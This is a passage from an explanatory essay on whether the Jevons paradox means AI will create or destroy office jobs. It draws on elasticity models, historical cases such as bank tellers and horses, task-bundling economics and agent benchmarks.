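The lump-of-labour fallacy is the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that every task a machine takes over leaves less for people. The Jevons paradox shows one way this belief can be wrong, but demand may not grow enough to protect a particular occupation. Someone can predict that contract reviewers will lose their jobs without committing the fallacy, for example because they think ε for contract reviews is low or expect the reviewers to find other work.

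### How the term reached AI

In January 2025 investors learned that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had built a leading chatbot for a fraction of what its American competitors had spent. Planet Money's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025) reports that shares in American technology companies plummeted at the news. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* notes that the sell-off hit Nvidia, which makes many of the chips used for AI, particularly hard. Investors presumably feared that more efficient models would need fewer chips.

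Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, disagreed. In a post on 27 January, which Fortune (2025) reproduces, he invoked the Jevons paradox and wrote: "As AI gets more efficient and accessible, we will see its use skyrocket". The resource in this case was computation, which Microsoft sells, so he had an interest in making this claim, but he could still be right.

*Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) reports an estimated elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud computing service in 2013. Newer studies of cloud computing find average elasticities between 0.63 and 0.94 for different groups of machines, and about 0.5 for a market where customers can also bid for spare capacity. Only the 2013 estimate is high enough for backfire. None of these studies measured demand for AI, which may be more elastic because people are still finding new uses for it.

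Energy use illustrates how fast demand must grow to outweigh an efficiency gain. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) cites Google's claim that the energy used by the median text prompt to its Gemini app fell 33-fold in one year. If that held for all prompts, their total energy use would rise only if people sent more than 33 times as many. Many users pay nothing per prompt, so the saving may reach them as longer answers or AI features in more products, which would also use up some of the energy saved.

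Even if total computation rises sharply, efficiency may not be the reason. Newer models can do things that older ones couldn't do at any price, and people would buy more computation for that alone. Separating the effect of efficiency from the effect of new capabilities is as hard as working out how much of the growth in Scottish iron production came from the hot blast.

### More computation, more output and more employment

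People now use Jevons's name for at least three different claims about AI: that more efficient models will increase total computing use, that cheaper office work will lead to more of it, and that faster office work will employ more people. Some people stretch the paradox further. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, describes their objection that cheap AI will spread throughout the economy and bring productivity and welfare gains for everyone.

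The contract firm shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose it starts with AI summaries that use one unit of computation per contract and save no time, so 120 contracts still take 360 hours. A new model then does the same work with half the computation. The firm can now afford an agent that does ten times as much work on each contract as the summaries did, using five units of computation. This cuts a person's time on each contract from three hours to one. At $100 for the hour and $20 for the computation, the fee falls from $300 to $120, and orders double.

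| Per week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Computation (units) | 120 | 1,200 |
| Contracts reviewed | 120 | 240 |
| Human hours | 360 | 240 |

Computation rises tenfold although the model is twice as efficient, so Nadella would be right about this firm. The firm reviews 120 more contracts a week, which doubles its output. But it needs a third fewer hours of human work, so it has enough work for fewer than seven of its ten staff.

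The three claims hold under different conditions. Output rises whenever the price falls and customers respond at all, which is the easiest condition to meet. Computation rises if the growth in demand for AI work outweighs the saving on each piece, and the firm's tenfold increase in AI work per contract is easily enough. Human hours would rise only if orders more than tripled. More computation can make this harder, because an agent that does more of each review leaves fewer hours for people.

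The same reasoning applies to how one person divides a working day. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) describes a "Jevons' Paradox for knowledge work". In its model, people who get better at a task spend more time on it only if more of that task can make up for less of another. A lawyer who becomes much faster at writing might settle by letter what used to take meetings, and so spend more of the day writing. But if every contract needs one reading and one phone call, a lawyer who reads faster will spend less time reading.

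Hill warns against treating the analogy as a law, because the rebound depends on demand, on what people can substitute and on other costs. In a model by the economist James Bessen, buyers respond less to lower prices as a market fills up, so an occupation could gain jobs from faster work for years and then lose them.

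## When cheaper office work creates more jobs

Several writers have applied the Jevons paradox to office workers and concluded that AI will create more jobs for them. In *Jevons Paradox for Knowledge Work* (December 2025), Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, predicted that demand for many kinds of work would rise 10-fold or 100-fold. In early 2026 the essayist David Oks wrote that demand for most of what people produce is "much more elastic than we recognize today". *The Jevons Paradox for Intelligence*, an essay in the magazine Arachne, defends the same view. *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, expects more firms and workers in law, accounting and consulting, which he calls the Jevons employment effect.

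Their argument needs four premises to reach its conclusion:

1. AI makes each office worker more productive.
2. The price of office work falls as a result.
3. Demand is elastic, so a 10 per cent price cut leads buyers to order over 10 per cent more.
4. People remain necessary to produce the additional work.
5. Therefore, office employment rises.

Steam engines made coal owners rich and horse breeders poor, as *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* (2026) puts it. Whether office workers are like coal or like horses depends on the fourth premise. Levie thinks people will stay necessary because agents need managing and a lot of context. If that is wrong, office workers could lose their jobs even if the first three premises are true.

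The first premise is probably true, but the gain across the whole economy is still small. American workers report a gain equal to 2.2 per cent of all work hours. Gains on particular tasks are much larger, but the gain that matters for employment is the one on the whole service a client buys.

### From productivity to jobs

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, works out when higher productivity raises employment in an industry. If A is output per hour of work and L is the number of hours, the industry's output is

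q = A × L

Bessen assumes that firms compete and that labour is their only cost, so the price equals the labour cost of one unit:

p = w / A

where w is the hourly wage. A reviewer who costs $100 an hour and completes a third of a review in that time produces reviews at $300 each. If buyers order D(p) units at price p, and the industry produces what they order, then D(w/A) = A × L, and so

L = D(w/A) / A

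Productivity (A) appears twice on the right because a higher A lowers the price, which increases orders, and also reduces the work each order takes. If A rises by 1 per cent, orders rise by about ε per cent and the hours per order fall by about 1 per cent, so employment changes by about ε − 1 per cent. (In calculus notation, d ln L / d ln A = ε − 1.) *You are not a horse* calls the fall in labour per unit the substitution effect and the growth in output the scale effect. Employment rises if the scale effect is larger, which in Bessen's model means that ε is above 1. The same condition applies to coal, with tons in place of hours of work.

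Suppose an industry has 100 reviewers who each complete 12 contracts a week, or 1,200 in total, for $300 each. Their productivity then doubles and the fee falls to $150. If the price elasticity of demand (ε) is 1.5, orders rise by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.83, to roughly 3,394 a week. Each reviewer can now complete 24 contracts a week, so the industry needs about 141 reviewers. If ε is 0.5, orders rise to about 1,697 a week and the industry needs about 71 reviewers.

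Levie's forecast is therefore compatible with job losses. A 10-fold rise in work done creates jobs only if output per hour rises less than 10-fold, and Levie doesn't say how much faster he expects people to work. PPC Land's *Why AI might create more marketing jobs, not fewer* gives an example from advertising, where agencies want each account manager to handle 64 clients instead of 35. They would need 83 per cent more clients to keep the same number of managers.

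The formula also suggests that AI's effect on total employment would be hard to see so far. If saving 2.2 per cent of hours raised productivity by about the same percentage, employment would rise by about 1.1 per cent if ε were 1.5, and fall by about 1.1 per cent if ε were 0.5. Many other things change employment by more than that over a few years.

In Bessen's model, faster progress in AI makes the effect on employment larger, whether that effect is a gain or a loss. If demand is elastic and the work still needs people, an industry that adopts AI quickly also hires quickly.

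### Why demand becomes less elastic

ε is unlikely to stay the same while the price keeps falling. Bessen starts from an idea of Jules Dupuit, a nineteenth-century French engineer, that people have many uses for a good and value some of them more than others. A first set of clothes is worth a lot to its owner, while cloth for curtains is worth buying only if it is cheap. When cloth is expensive, most uses cost more than they are worth, so a price cut adds many new uses to a small number of existing ones. When cloth is cheap, people already have most of what they want.

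Contract reviews could follow the same pattern. Suppose the clients in one town sign 480 contracts a week, and the value they put on a review ranges evenly from nothing to $400. At $300, they order reviews of the 120 contracts for which a review is worth more than that. If the fee is always $100 per hour of human work and staff work 36 hours a week, then halving the time per review again and again has these effects:

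| Hours per review | Fee | Reviews per week | Staff needed | ε at that fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $300 | 120 | 10 | 3 |
| 1.5 | $150 | 300 | 12.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | $75 | 390 | 8.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.375 | $37.50 | 435 | 4.5 | 0.1 |

The first halving adds 2.5 jobs and the second removes more than four. Employment peaks at a fee of $200, where ε is exactly 1. Below that fee, most of the contracts worth reviewing are already reviewed, and faster work mainly reduces hours. Bessen proves that ε is also above 1 at high prices and below 1 at low prices for several other common distributions of value, including the normal and lognormal.

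He then estimates ε at the beginning and end of long records for three American industries.

| Industry | Early ε | Late ε |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold while consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold. Ignoring trade, that implies over three times as much work. Productivity kept rising in the twentieth century, but employment fell. Makers of broadwoven cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, and the number at steelmakers fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000. Imports took some of these jobs, but Bessen attributes most of the decline to technology and changing demand.

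Bessen calls his elasticities very rough. He also assumes a lognormal distribution, which makes ε fall as the price falls, so his method partly produces the decline in the table. The employment record is better evidence, because jobs first grew and then shrank while productivity rose throughout. Rising incomes could explain some of this, but prices changed far more than incomes. Between 1810 and 2011, American output per person rose 30-fold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold.

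Office work may not follow the same path. Cloth, steel and cars are fairly uniform products, but software and legal advice can take new forms when they become cheap. Bessen says that new technology can create products that meet untapped needs, which would raise demand again. Levie expects this, predicting that most AI use will go to projects that nobody would otherwise have started. But AI could also take an industry through the rise and fall in jobs much faster than the power loom did. Bessen limits his forecast to the next ten or twenty years, partly because markets with elastic demand today might be saturated by then. In *Automation and Jobs* (2019), he concludes that automation might not cause mass unemployment but may well force people to move to new industries and learn new skills.

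### Bank tellers and bookkeepers

Optimists about AI and jobs often point to cash machines. The United States had about 100,000 of them by 1990 and about 400,000 by 2015, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). Yet the number of bank tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, as the Ford School's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* reports.

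Cash machines reduced the number of tellers in a branch from about 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened 43 per cent more of them in urban areas. The usual explanation is a Jevons effect, and *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox* (Chang, 2026) repeats it to argue that AI will increase legal work.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem that cash machines created teller jobs. With 35 per cent fewer tellers per branch and 43 per cent more branches, banks would need about 7 per cent fewer tellers in urban areas (0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93). Chang cites an increase of 123,440 tellers, but it happened between 1999 and 2009, a different period. Regulators had also relaxed the rules on where banks could open branches, so some of the growth would probably have happened without cash machines.

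The number of full-time tellers has since roughly halved, from 332,000 in 2010 to 164,000 in 2022, according to *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026). (The Ford School's figure for 2010 is higher, presumably because many tellers work part-time.) Oks attributes the fall to the smartphone. Cash machines took over some of the teller's tasks in a branch, but mobile banking gave customers little reason to visit a branch at all. The number of branches per person peaked in 2009 and has since fallen by nearly 30 per cent.

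To his credit, Oks published this a few weeks after defending the Jevons argument for AI. The bank branch example shows why an estimate of ε, the elasticity of demand, can go out of date. Someone who measured demand for branches in 2005 might have found it elastic, but smartphones later gave customers a substitute. Bessen's model leaves out close substitutes. The same could happen to contract reviewers if cheaper reviews first brought them more clients and companies later began to use standard terms that nobody needs to review.

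Bookkeeping is a harder case for the optimists because the market for the service grew, yet Angelo writes that accounting software "gutted" bookkeeping jobs. He says the accounting industry's growth went to a smaller number of highly skilled accountants. He gives no figures, but the official projections to 2034 also show more accountants and fewer bookkeeping clerks. Levie treats accounting software as a good example of the Jevons paradox, since only the largest companies could afford it in the 1970s and every barbershop could by the 2000s. Barbershops did get better accounts, but a barber who buys the software has less reason to pay a bookkeeper.

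Levie's example of job growth is marketing. He estimates that the number of Americans in marketing jobs has risen more than fivefold since the 1970s, a figure he says came from an AI. He attributes the rise to software and online advertising, which let small businesses run campaigns that only large companies could once afford. This explanation is plausible, but the American workforce also grew over that period and the internet created many new places to advertise, so cheaper marketing work may account for only part of the rise.

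### When prices do not fall

Higher productivity lowers the cost of a service, but the firm decides whether to lower its price. Oks reports that a cash machine handled a transaction for 27 cents, compared with $1.07 for a teller, and that banks could lower their fees or keep the difference. Firms with few competitors have less reason to lower prices.

If the firms pass on only half of the saving, the fee falls from $300 to $225 instead of $150. With an ε of 1.5, orders rise by 54 per cent, to about 1,848 a week, and the firms need only 77 of their 100 reviewers, so 23 people lose their jobs even though demand is elastic. Keeping all 100 would require an ε of about 2.4. Even when competition brings prices down, the layoffs may come first, because a firm can cut staff as soon as the work gets faster.

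Under hourly billing, a client automatically pays less if AI cuts a contract review from three hours to an hour and a half. But the firm then earns half as much per contract, which gives it a reason to raise its hourly rate, do more work on each contract or avoid AI. Firms could charge a fixed fee instead, but few have switched. Chang cites a 2025 Bloomberg Law report in which 39 per cent of law firms had expected AI to change how they bill, but only 9 per cent had seen it happen.

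Chang thinks that clients should be willing to pay higher hourly rates to lawyers who get more done per hour, and that firms will compete more on quality than on price. This undercuts the essay's claim that lower costs will let people who can't afford lawyers hire them. If the hourly rate doubles when the hours halve, a review still costs $300. In Bessen's formula, w has risen as much as A, so the price w/A hasn't changed. Existing clients might like the faster service, but people who couldn't afford a $300 review before still can't.

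Higher standards could keep lawyers busy even if prices stay the same. Chang points out that lawyers did more thorough research after the legal database Lexis arrived in 1973, and that legal documents became longer once offices had word processors. If a contract firm uses all the time it saves to read more closely, it needs as many people as before. That protects existing jobs, but it adds new ones only if clients pay for more hours.

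Licensing can also keep prices high. American states restrict who may give legal advice, which limits competition from people and software that could offer it more cheaply. Chang reports that at least a dozen states have begun to explore reforms. Looser rules would probably lower prices and increase demand for legal help, but some of the new work would go to people who aren't lawyers. A 2003 British study found that specialists without a law degree often got better results than lawyers on routine matters.

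### Unmet demand for lawyers

Law is probably the best case for elastic demand in office work, because so many people go without legal help. Chang cites a finding by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, that low-income Americans got inadequate help or none for 92 per cent of their civil legal problems. The organisations it funds receive nearly two million requests a year and turn away 49 per cent of them.

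Chang concedes that a family in poverty may need a lawyer but be unable to afford one, even if the fee falls from $250 an hour to $25. He argues that legal aid organisations will buy the work on such families' behalf. If AI cuts the labour cost of defending a tenant by 80 per cent, a clinic with a fixed budget can represent five tenants for the cost of one.

That would help the tenants greatly, but it would create no jobs. The clinic would handle five times as many cases with a fifth of the labour on each, so it would need the same number of staff. Any buyer who spends a fixed budget has an ε of exactly 1. Legal aid employment would grow only if governments and donors gave more money, perhaps because each dollar achieved more. They could also decide that the clinics now need less money.

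Chang also cites an estimate, from a 2020 podcast, that 77 per cent of the potential demand for legal services is invisible to the current market of about $437 billion a year. If that percentage measures the amount of legal work, meeting all of the demand would raise output about 4.3-fold (1 / 0.23). If lawyers became more than 4.3 times as productive, the profession would need fewer hours of work than it does now, even after meeting all of that demand.

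The growth of electronic discovery, the search through emails and other digital files for evidence in lawsuits, is better evidence for Chang's view. Software made the search much more efficient, and courts and lawyers responded by searching more documents. Bessen notes that paralegal jobs increased as the software boomed. But the number of emails and files was also growing rapidly, so some of this work would have appeared without better software.

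Chang also expects regulation to create more work for lawyers. The cost of complying with rules gives legislators a reason to limit their number. If AI lowers that cost, they may write more rules, which lawyers will have to interpret and litigate. This could create jobs even if existing clients hardly respond to lower prices. Chang quotes the law professor Paul Ohm, who thinks such an expansion of the regulatory state is something "we should resist".

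### How elastic the demand for office work is

Arguments about AI and office jobs depend on ε, but there is little evidence on its value for office services. The economist Alex Imas and a co-author identify ε in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* as one of the two variables that decide whether AI leads to hiring or layoffs, along with the number of tasks in a job. They give no estimates for office work, and Bessen leaves the demand response to AI as a question for researchers.

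Without measurements, people argue from examples. In a reply to Oks reproduced in *The Jevons Paradox for Intelligence*, the writer Clay Wren agrees that demand for software is elastic but asks whether anyone believes that demand for legal document review or tax preparation is "infinitely elastic". For jobs to grow, ε only has to be above 1. But Wren is probably right about tax returns. Cheaper preparation might attract people who now fill in their own forms, but a household won't file two returns a year because they cost less. Food is the classic example of a market where demand grows little as prices fall. PPC Land notes that farming became far more productive while people kept eating about as much, and that farming's share of American employment fell from 40 per cent in 1900 to under 2 per cent in 2024.

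*The Jevons Paradox for Intelligence* counters that firms will use AI to sell new services as well as to speed up old ones. For example, the law firm A&O Shearman has built a contract-drafting tool that hundreds of firms use, and tax advisers plan to offer more detailed forecasts. These examples show that suppliers expect demand for new products, but not that clients will spend more in total. A drafting tool with hundreds of customers may also need very few additional lawyers.

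*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) provides an estimate for a different product, using a million records of businesses' use of Anthropic's Claude through its programming interface, for which customers pay by the amount of text. Costlier tasks were more common overall, probably because businesses use AI most where it is most capable and valuable. Among similar tasks, however, a 1 per cent higher cost was associated with 0.29 per cent less use. The researchers call this finding preliminary.

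Demand for office work could be highly elastic even though Appel and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.29 for AI, because AI is often a small part of the cost of the finished work. In the earlier example of the 60-minute task, the agent's run cost $5 and the person's remaining time cost $53.33. Making the run 10 per cent cheaper would cut the total cost by less than 1 per cent. Even if ε for the finished work were 3, its sales, and AI use with them, would rise by only about 2.6 per cent. That is close to the 2.9 per cent that Appel and colleagues' estimate implies, although their result could have other explanations.

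In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives expected productivity to rise by 1.4 per cent and employment to fall by 0.7 per cent, which implies a rough ε of 0.5 in Bessen's model. Employees expected employment to rise by 0.5 per cent, which would imply an ε of about 1.4 if they expected the same productivity gain. Neither group was asked about demand, and the executives may expect to keep some of the savings as profit, which would make ε look lower than it is. But the two estimates fall on opposite sides of 1, so executives and employees disagree about whether AI will increase or reduce employment overall.

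## Whether people stay necessary as AI takes over tasks

Even if the employees are right about demand, cheaper office work creates jobs only if producing the extra output requires people. The standard cautionary example is horses, which lost nearly all of their work in the twentieth century even though demand for transport boomed.

### What happened to horses

For a long time, better transport created more work for horses. The essay *learning more from horse employment history* reports that a horse can pull about 50 times as much cargo on a canal as on a road, yet demand for horses at least held steady after England's canal boom began around 1750. Railways were a more direct threat. Between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport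 quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* quotes a peak of 3.25 million working horses in England in 1901. *You are not a horse* reports that the American horse population grew from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920.

The internal combustion engine then took over short journeys as well as long ones, and ploughing. By 1960 American farms had only about 3 million horses and mules, so a forecast based on the horse's record up to 1900 would have been badly wrong. The change took decades, partly because early tractors could plough a field but couldn't work between rows of growing crops. In 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor.

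Economists often reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a task at which they are least far behind the machine. The horse essay shows why this didn't save horses. Suppose a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing, because it gives up 5 ton-miles of haulage to plough an acre, while the tractor gives up 10. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor can haul 10 more ton-miles. But if that haulage earns less than the horse's daily upkeep, the farmer is better off without the horse. In the same way, the task in which people have a comparative advantage may not pay enough to live on.

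People also differ from horses because they can use the new machines, whereas horses "can't drive a tractor", as *what about the horses* puts it. This is a good argument about AI assistants, which do little without a user, but a weaker one about AI agents, which need less direction. Some economic models assume that people stay necessary. In *The Directions of Technical Change*, for example, AI always takes up some of a worker's time for supervision, so nothing gets done without a person.

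### The O-ring model

The best formal argument that partial automation helps workers takes its name from the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described production processes in which one bad step can ruin the whole product. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the idea to the tasks within a job. Output is the product of the quality of each task:

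output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. A firm can give any task to a machine that does it at a fixed quality, which leaves the worker more time for the others.

Suppose a contract reviewer has four equally demanding tasks: reading the contract, comparing it with the client's terms, drafting amendments and negotiating them. Output is the product of the four tasks' qualities, and each quality is 1, so output is 1. The firm then automates the reading and comparing, which AI does at a quality of 0.6. The reviewer now has twice as much time for drafting and negotiating, so the quality of each rises to 2, and output is 0.6 × 0.6 × 2 × 2 = 1.44. The reviewer produces 44 per cent more even though AI does half of the job worse than a person did. If the AI's quality were 0.5, output would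 be 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1, the same as before automation.

In general, if AI does k of n tasks at quality θ, output changes by a factor of

θ^k × (n / (n − k))^(n − k)

The break-even quality is about 0.42 for automating one of the four tasks, 0.5 for two and 0.63 for three. AI with a quality of 0.6 would therefore reduce output if the firm used it for three tasks.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices of "exposure" to AI, which add up the tasks that AI can do, overstate how many workers it will displace. They also find that partial automation can raise workers' income by making their remaining tasks more valuable. Whether it also increases the number of workers depends on the elasticity of demand.

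The size of the gain depends on how much the extra time improves the work. If quality rose only with the square root of time, doubling the time for drafting and negotiating would raise the quality of each to 1.41, and output in the example would fall to 0.72. The AI would then need a quality of at least 0.71 to be worth using. Many office tasks probably have such diminishing returns, since spending twice as long on an amendment rarely makes it twice as good.

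### When AI can do the last task

The reviewer gains because they can spend the time saved on the tasks AI doesn't do. Once AI does all four tasks, output no longer depends on the reviewer, and the firm compares the cost of the two ways of working.

Suppose the reviewer costs $100, AI costs $5 per task, and clients pay in proportion to output. The table shows the cost of one unit of output as AI improves.

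| Quality of AI | Output per reviewer, two tasks automated | Cost per unit, two tasks automated | Cost per unit, all four automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.96 | $56 | $83 |
| 0.8 | 2.56 | $43 | $49 |
| 0.9 | 3.24 | $34 | $30 |

In every row, automating two tasks costs less than automating one or three. The reviewer therefore keeps the same two tasks and becomes steadily more productive as AI improves, until AI quality reaches about 0.85 and the firm replaces the reviewer completely. This matches a result in Gans and Goldfarb's model, where firms may automate several tasks at once even though the technology improves smoothly. Rising productivity and pay are therefore weak evidence that a job is safe.

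The example assumes that a client is as happy with several mediocre reviews as with one excellent one. A company negotiating a merger would rather have the excellent one, so people will probably stay necessary for longer where quality matters most.

Imas and a co-author add, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, that firms have more reason to automate a task when workers have few other tasks left. In their example, automating a task costs $10 million. If a firm has 100 people in a role, each costing $100,000 a year, automating their only remaining task saves $10 million a year, and the investment pays for itself in one year. If they have 20 tasks that take equal time, automating one frees 5 per cent of their time, worth at most $500,000 a year, and the investment takes at least 20 years to pay off.

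Imas and a co-author therefore worry more about truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who have at least seven or eight tasks. By the same reasoning, the most vulnerable office workers are those who do one thing all day, such as entering data. Consultants are safer for now, but each task that AI takes over makes it more attractive to invest in automating the next one.

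### Strong and weak bundles

The O-ring model assumes that a firm can automate any task without disturbing the others, but in practice separating a task from a job can be expensive. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks. AI can either help a person with one task or do that task alone and leave the other to the person. If the tasks are cheap to separate, the bundle is weak, so AI takes over one task, the job shrinks, and people lose work once demand is inelastic enough. If the tasks are expensive to separate, the bundle is strong, and AI improves the work without removing the person.

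Travel agents had a weak bundle, meaning that some of their tasks could be separated from the rest. Online booking took over searching for flights and issuing tickets, and employment is now more than 60 per cent below its dot-com-era peak, according to Silicon Continent. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025. Garicano thinks the remaining agents earn more because they kept the strong part of the job, such as planning complicated trips. Some of the rise could also come from the lowest-paid agents leaving.

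A bundle is stronger if nobody can predict which task a customer will need. Wu spent time with a Chinese customer service company that had used its own AI model for two years and still needed people. A senior manager there said that separating routine questions from delicate ones would mean switching constantly between AI and staff, and coordinating this would cost too much. Bundles are also stronger if doing one task makes a person better at another, as when a reviewer who has read the whole contract negotiates it better. When a person and an AI produce something together, it can also be hard to tell which of them caused a mistake, so clients and regulators want one person to be responsible for all of the work.

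Learning on the job may delay the effects of AI. In the model in *Workflows and Automation*, workers keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, because the practice makes them better at their other tasks. Automating the first few tasks in a group linked this way barely changes output, but automating the remaining ones raises it much more. A firm that sees little benefit from AI at first could therefore see a large one later that its earlier figures gave no reason to expect.

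Strong bundles don't protect everyone. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that bundling can preserve a top job while eliminating the job of the less expert worker who used to do the automated task. A junior at the contract firm who does only first readings faces that risk.

Bundles of tasks can also weaken. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026) summarises a talk in which Garicano called unbundling, not automation, the real threat to workers. If AI makes coordination easier, it can take more tasks out of each job. Workers could keep their job titles but lose most of the tasks that made their jobs well paid. More people can then do the remaining work, and pay falls.

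### Agents that take whole projects

An agent that completes a whole project removes both of the protections described so far, because the person has no remaining tasks to focus on and the firm doesn't need to hand work back and forth. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as a sequence of steps, of which AI can do several consecutive ones as a chain. They find that comparative advantage can then fail to predict which steps people do and which AI does.

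Handovers are one reason a firm may give an AI agent even a step that a person does better. Suppose a job has three steps that each take a person 30 minutes, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes 20 minutes, whether it does one step or all three. If the person keeps the middle step because they do it better, the job takes 20 + 30 + 20 = 70 minutes of human time. If the agent does all three steps, the job takes 20 minutes of human time, plus the time to fix any mistakes.

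The Remote Labor Index tests how often AI agents can complete whole freelance projects to the standard a client would expect from a professional. Its 240 real projects, in fields such as software, design and data analysis, represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The best agent completed 2.5 per cent of projects when the index came out. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

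At a rate of 15.8 per cent, five in six projects still fell short, but the average project represents about 25 hours of work, so completing one is much more than helping with a task. However, freelance projects are the easiest kind of work to separate from a job, because the client has already written down what is needed and sent it to a stranger. Agents will probably take longer to replace employees whose work depends on colleagues and unwritten knowledge.

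If agents do become good enough, workers could lose out even if they keep their jobs. *The Jevons Misunderstanding*, an essay on how people misuse the paradox, argues that people may stay employed at lower wages, because growth in a market does not determine who gets the money.

### Accountability and trust

Garicano replies that firms need people for more than completing tasks. Someone has to decide what no contract or process has settled, such as what happens when an electrician and a plumber need the same wall on the same day. People are more willing to accept such decisions, and to share what they know, if they trust the person in charge and can blame or sue that person when things go wrong. An AI agent has no reputation to lose, and a court cannot make it pay.

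Garicano accepts that AI could in principle acquire this standing, but notes that company registers, professional licensing and courts took centuries to build and have no equivalents for AI. This may be less of an obstacle than he suggests, because a company that sells AI contract reviews can already take on liability and buy insurance. A client can therefore have someone to sue even if no person has read the contract.

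A firm may also need only a few people to be accountable for its work. One lawyer could sign all 240 of the contract firm's weekly reviews if checking them took little time. Even if the law always required a human signature, it might protect only one of ten jobs. Accountability protects more jobs when the signer must understand the work in detail, as an auditor does.

### Work that may never be worth automating

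AI might not replace everyone, even if it could do every job. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, considers an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, given enough computing power. Because that power is limited, using it for one task means not using it for another.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows. His possible examples include customer support, design and the work of judges, which are largely office work. In his model, computers eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could not keep up with growing demand for it. People may keep some supplementary work forever because computing power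 is more valuable elsewhere.

This protects jobs but limits pay. If it takes $30 of computing power to do what a designer does in an hour, no firm will pay the designer more than $30. As computing power grows and the number of people doesn't, labour's share of national income falls towards zero, even though people may still have work.

That end point could be far off. By Restrepo's figures, the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If replacing a person took as much computing power as a brain has, today's computers could replace only 1,000 to 100,000 people. Software may need far less than a brain does, so this is a rough illustration, not a limit on AI.

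Restrepo also argues that total wages would be higher than in an economy without AI. If they weren't, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce as before and earn what they used to. The argument holds only if these workers don't have to compete with AI companies for land, energy and other scarce resources. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, add that today's economy is already partly automated, so a comparison with one that has no computers doesn't show whether full automation would benefit today's workers. They also worry that the owners of AI would gain enough political power to change how income is shared.

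Thompson and colleagues think automation may stay uneconomic for a long time. They cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do, in which people remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halves every year. Costs may fall much faster for office work. If AI costs 1,000 times as much as a person for a task, halving the cost every year closes the gap in about ten years, while Roodman and Bye's 13-fold annual fall closes it in under three.

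### Preference for human service

Some buyers may want a person even if AI does the work equally well. Restrepo doubts this will hold up. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never tires, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human. Thompson and colleagues respond with the example of sport, where human struggle is part of what the audience pays for.

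There is some experimental evidence for such a preference. *You are not a horse* reports that people value human-made art 44 per cent more if others can't have it, but AI-generated art only 21 per cent more. The essay also gives the best case against relying on this preference, the economist Philip Trammell's argument that AI will keep inventing new products that compete with human ones. Coca-Cola's original drink similarly fell from half of the soda market to under a fifth as new drinks appeared, even though many people stayed loyal to it.

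In the essay's own cautious estimate, if AI took over 85 per cent of spending and 30 per cent of the rest paid for human labour, workers would still receive 4.5 per cent of all spending. That would be enough to keep people from being displaced as horses were, but most of it would go to carers, teachers, performers and skilled tradespeople, since few clients will pay more for a contract review because a person wrote it.

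### A simulated labour market

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a job market in which AI can fill whole positions. It has 300 people and 25 firms, and AI systems apply for the same jobs as people at 70 per cent of the human wage. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant, dismiss people when the saving covers the cost of firing them, and add positions when they expect to profit. The table compares each simulated market with the same market without AI.

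| ε | Change in unemployment rate (percentage points) | Change in number of people employed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +7.2 | −21.6 |
| 2 | +4.1 | −12.2 |
| 4 | +0.7 | −2.2 |
| 8 | +0.3 | −0.8 |

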